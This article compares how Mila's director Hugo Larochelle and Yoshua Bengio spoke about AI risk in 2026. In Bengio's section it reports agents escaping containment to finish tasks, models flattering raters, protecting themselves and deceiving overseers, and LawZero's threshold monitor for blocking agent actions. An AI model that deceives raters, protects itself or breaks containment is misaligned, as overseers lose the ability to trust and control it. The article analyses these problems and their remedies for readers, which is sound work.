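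According to the same report, Mila had 197 faculty members, 1,222 student researchers and 657 research projects under way in October 2025. Its researchers had published 725 peer-reviewed articles in a year, and Mila had worked with 227 organisations on adopting AI and supported 12 new startups. Mila (2026) counted over 90 papers by its researchers at the main NeurIPS conference of 2026. These totals don't separate safety from capabilities research, so they don't show how Mila divides its effort between them.

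The public money is no easier to divide. Quebec gave Mila $36 million in February 2026 to sustain its AI research. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the federal government committed more than $200 million in total in June to Mila, its two sister institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Capabilities research continues. On 11 September, days before the conference, Mila announced a partnership to establish a scaling law for world models, which predict how an environment will change and are useful for controlling robots. A scaling law describes how a model improves as its developers add data and computing power.

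### Open tools for agents

Mila and Mozilla became partners in March 2026. Their first project included ways to keep AI agents' memories of users private, according to Mila (2026). At ALL IN they announced a much larger project, a free package of software that would let a small business, a hospital or a government run open-source AI on its own machines. Mozilla put in the first $5 million, and Hypertec, a Canadian hardware company, added $1 million. Mila leads the technical work.

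The package has two parts. One is a public standard for how the components connect, so users can replace any of them with a better one. The other is a working version that organisations can install, with built-in access controls. A manufacturer could use it to search its manuals and past project files without sending them to an AI company. The federal government has made Mila responsible for the open-source part of its AI strategy and is negotiating further support. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, put the amount "in the tens of millions" (*Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*, 2026).

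Open tools have safety advantages because outsiders can inspect the code, and a hospital that controls its own system can decide what an agent can access. Pisano made a similar argument for the ROOST partnership, saying AI safety should not be left to a few large companies "making trade-offs behind closed doors".

But the oversight that Larochelle welcomed in the same interview doesn't suit this work well. Evaluators inside the large labs can examine what those labs build and how they respond to incidents, but they can't see what an agent does on a manufacturer's own server, and no lab can switch that agent off remotely. Each organisation would have to do the monitoring itself, and most small businesses have nobody who knows how. The access controls in Mila's package could help, and if Mila also built in good monitoring, its users would not need to develop their own. Mila is in a position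 to do this, and it would be a practical way to carry out the second step Larochelle described.

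## How his public statements compare with Yoshua Bengio's warnings

On 15 September 2026, Bengio told AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI. He then spoke at ALL IN, the conference that opened the next day and where Larochelle gave his podcast interview. Their statements that week offer the closest comparison because both men were speaking soon after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Larochelle talked about evaluators, monitoring and trust, according to Guglielminetti's summary. Bengio called for treaties and said that in the extreme case AI could destroy humanity, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

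### Why Bengio thinks agents lie and cheat

A few days earlier, Bengio had published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which explains the incidents with hypotheses based on how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People wrote that text in pursuit of their own goals, and the model reproduces patterns that carry those goals. Then, in reinforcement learning, developers score what the model does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do this with problems whose answers they can check, tasks the model carries out using software or by dealing with people, and conduct that human raters approve of.

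Problems arise when bad behaviour earns a high score. Raters often prefer a flattering answer to a true one, so training produces flattery. Bengio also thinks an agent can come to protect itself even though nobody gave it that goal, because staying in operation helps with almost any task. Agents whose goals overlap have a similar reason to coordinate. *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026) reports a CTV interview in which Bengio applied this reasoning to the summer's agents. He said they had a particular task to solve and were prepared to sacrifice other aims, such as staying inside their containment, to solve it.

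Larger models trained for longer get better at finding ways to reach a goal. Bengio therefore expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless companies change how they train them.

His account fits the incidents well, but he produced it afterwards, and it doesn't show how much each stage of training contributes. If most of the trouble comes from careless scoring, a company could score more carefully and penalise the cheating it catches. But Bengio notes that a model can deceive its raters or keep information from them.

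Larochelle has not given a comparable explanation in his reported interviews. The measures he supports would help people notice when an agent misbehaves, while Bengio also wants to remove the cause of the misbehavior.

### Treaties, licences and an appeal to staff

Bengio told AFP that the central threat was agents that "have the ability to get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company". He also worried that AI could form personal bonds with people and persuade them to act against the common good, and that it might eventually act in the physical world without human help. He acknowledged that the destruction of humanity was an extreme case but said that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious.

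*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, lists catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), concentration of power and loss of control as global threats, and calls the dangers "real and imminent". Bengio proposes that governments license developers of the most powerful systems, as they do in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, report all security incidents, and show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. A check only before release would have come too late for the summer's agents. Insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful, since insurers charge more for bigger risks, but no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes.

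He compares the problem to nuclear weapons, which also required international agreements. The comparison works in one respect, since no country can protect itself alone from what developers elsewhere release. It is weaker on enforcement, because inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, but anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them. Bengio himself pointed out in October that the history isn't encouraging either. In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year.

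That remark comes from *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), an essay of 8 October addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio admits that he played down warnings about AI risk for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved, and that ChatGPT changed his mind. He says Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have often spoken about the risk but haven't done enough about it. He rejects the argument that each company must race against China and its American rivals. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, which helps explain why he appealed to individual employees.

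Bengio concedes that people inside these companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, which is a good argument against his appeal. If the most worried employees leave, fewer people remain to object to a reckless release or to tell an independent evaluator which records to ask for. He answers that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that nonprofits like his own need the staff.

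### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system that is supposed to understand and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Given a statement that is either true or false, such as "this command will delete patient records", it would estimate the probability that the statement is true. The LawZero paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* distinguishes between honestly predicting what will happen and making predictions in order to influence what happens. To get honest predictions, the researchers want a training process that doesn't depend on the consequences of the model's answers. The system's first job would be to check other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if

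P(harm | action, circumstances) > t,

where t is a limit chosen beforehand. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* It started with $40 million from philanthropists, and on 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars more. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reports that this will pay for more researchers and a large computing facility, partly in Canada. LawZero also plans to open an office in Berlin.

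An honest predictor can still be wrong, and the limit t is hard to choose because harmful actions get through if it is too high, and if it is too low, the system blocks so much ordinary work that a business will want to switch it off.

### Where the two men differ

The table sets Bengio's statements of September and October 2026 beside everything journalists and organisers have reported from Larochelle since his appointment.

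| | Bengio | Larochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Loss of control over agents, misuse, concentration of power | Fake videos and lost income for news organisations (2025); autonomous agents, with no particular harm named (2026) |
| Urgency | "Real and imminent" | No timescale reported |
| Who should act | Governments together, companies, individual employees | AI companies and independent evaluators |
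| Remedy | Treaties, licences, insurance, incident reports, AI without goals | Evaluators inside labs, monitoring of agents, AI literacy |
| Adoption | Society needs time to prepare | Businesses can adopt AI widely; oversight should earn the trust needed |
| Leading companies | Taking "reckless risks" | Google became less open, which he found understandable |

Larochelle and Bengio are closest on the role of independent experts. Larochelle welcomed the prospect of companies giving evaluators access, while Bengio wants to require developers to satisfy such experts before they can proceed. If the arrangement is voluntary, a company could still release a model after an evaluator publishes an alarming report about it.

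Their projects differ more sharply than their remarks on oversight. Bengio argues that giving AI systems goals and letting them act is a large part of the danger. Mila, under Larochelle, is leading the technical work on open software for running agents, and he advises Tiptree, whose agent does research tasks. Bengio's LawZero also hopes to speed up scientific discovery, so the two men want similar benefits from AI but are working on different kinds of system. Their disagreement is only partial, though. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio proposes using Scientist AI to reject dangerous outputs from untrustworthy agents, which is useful only if people keep using agents.

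Both also value research that is independent of companies. Larochelle argued for universities on the grounds that companies neglect some useful topics, while Bengio argues that a company's safety work can conflict with its main goal of shipping the next model. Larochelle had left a leading AI company a year before Bengio's appeal, but the reason Hemmadi reported was openness, not safety.

### Open scepticism at the same conference

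Someone who says little about catastrophe may privately think the fears are foolish. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, said something like this publicly at ALL IN. He complained that people "throw out numbers, like a 10 per cent chance" of human extinction, and said such a figure is "not a mathematical result" and misleads the public. He was more concerned about "less sci-fi risks", such as cyberattacks and AI systems that help people make biological weapons, according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*. Two days earlier, Donald Trump had gone further and dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

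Gomez is right that nobody can use data to calculate the chance of extinction. But governments still have to make decisions about events that have never happened, and a low estimate has no more mathematical basis than a high one. His objection also doesn't address much of Bengio's case, since Bengio gave no percentage to AFP or to the Security Council. A biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, so Gomez rejected the extinction estimates but didn't deny that AI is dangerous.

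Larochelle is not reported to have called the fear of extinction exaggerated, unscientific or a distraction, or to have endorsed it. But like Gomez, he is interested in earning enough public trust for people to adopt AI. According to Be Giant, easing fears about the technology was a common message from industry leaders at the conference.

### Two open letters

Signatures on open letters could show more clearly what Larochelle thinks. On 22 October 2025, seven weeks after he became director, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", or AI that surpasses human intelligence. The signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific agreement that such systems can be built safely, and strong public support. Bengio, Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's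 *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025).

On 13 October 2026 more than 400 scientists, including nearly 70 Canadians, published a letter on AI containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. They want an international body to set standards for containment and keep a record of failures. Companies would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the public would eventually learn of it. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that Bengio and Hinton also signed this letter.

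The news articles on these letters do not mention Larochelle, but that is little evidence about whether he signed, because reporters pick out the famous names. The superintelligence statement had more than 1,500 signatures when BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* appeared, and later had 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. BetaKit had interviewed Larochelle as Mila's new director and might have noticed his name among the 70 Canadians on the containment letter, so the lack of a mention is slight evidence that he didn't sign that one.

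Even if it were confirmed that Larochelle did not sign, that would not prove he disagrees. The containment letter is close to what he said about monitoring agents and transparency, and he could easily support it but not have seen it in time. The superintelligence statement goes much further, and someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously could refuse to sign it because they think a ban is unenforceable or don't want to commit their institute to one.

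### Why they sound so different

Larochelle may simply be less worried than Bengio. His optimism about adoption in 2025, Mila's work on agents, and his failure to mention catastrophe in any reported interview all suggest this. On the other hand, he has co-written research on making language models safer, and by September 2026 he too was concerned about autonomous agents, which Bengio considers the central threat. Bengio has confessed that he once ignored the danger because he loved his work. The same motive could be attributed to any AI researcher who disagrees with him, so the confession is not evidence about Larochelle in particular, even though Larochelle is his former student.

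Larochelle's job may be another reason. When a Scientific Director calls for a ban or tells people to leave their employers, many will assume that the institute agrees. Mila's professors have their own opinions, and the institute also has to consider its government funders and company partners. Bengio now speaks mainly for himself and a safety nonprofit. His tone also varies with the setting. At ALL IN, in the same week as his warning to AFP, he said he wanted LawZero's technology to "leapfrog the frontier models" and strengthen the position of countries like Canada and Germany. That is much closer to Larochelle's talk of bringing intelligence into the economy than to the speech to the Security Council.

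The job cannot fully explain the difference, however, because Bengio held it himself when he began to warn about AI. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) quotes him as saying that he changed his scientific direction in 2023, two years before he stepped down. In 2024, while still director, he endorsed a letter from current and former AI company employees asking for more openness about the risks. As a new director, Larochelle may not feel as free to speak as a founder with a Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Still, a director of Mila can evidently say more than Larochelle has said.

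The two men may also have divided the work between them, though no one has reported either of them describing such an arrangement. Bengio gave up the directorship partly to concentrate on safety. LawZero, a well-funded organisation devoted to catastrophic risk, began inside Mila, which is now its operating partner. Mila therefore has less need to make catastrophic risk its own theme, although it runs its own AI Safety Studio. Even under such an arrangement, Larochelle could still say that he shares Bengio's fears.

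Bengio's praise for Larochelle on his appointment makes a serious quarrel between them less likely. Bengio is willing to criticise people by name, so his praise means a little more than the usual courtesy towards a successor. But he could admire Larochelle's research and leadership and still think him too relaxed about the risk of catastrophe. The praise also dates from September 2025, before the break-ins and Bengio's strongest appeals.

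News reports make it harder to tell who speaks for Mila. Van Dyk's article of September 2026, a French translation of a CTV report, calls Bengio Mila's founder and scientific director, although he gave up the directorship a year and a half earlier. The mistake is easy to make because he now holds the same title at LawZero. The subtitle of Be Giant's November article credits Mila with building Scientist AI, though the article correctly names LawZero. Bengio's own website sends media enquiries to Mila's press office. A reader could easily mistake his call to leave the AI companies for Mila's official advice, but Larochelle has never given such advice.
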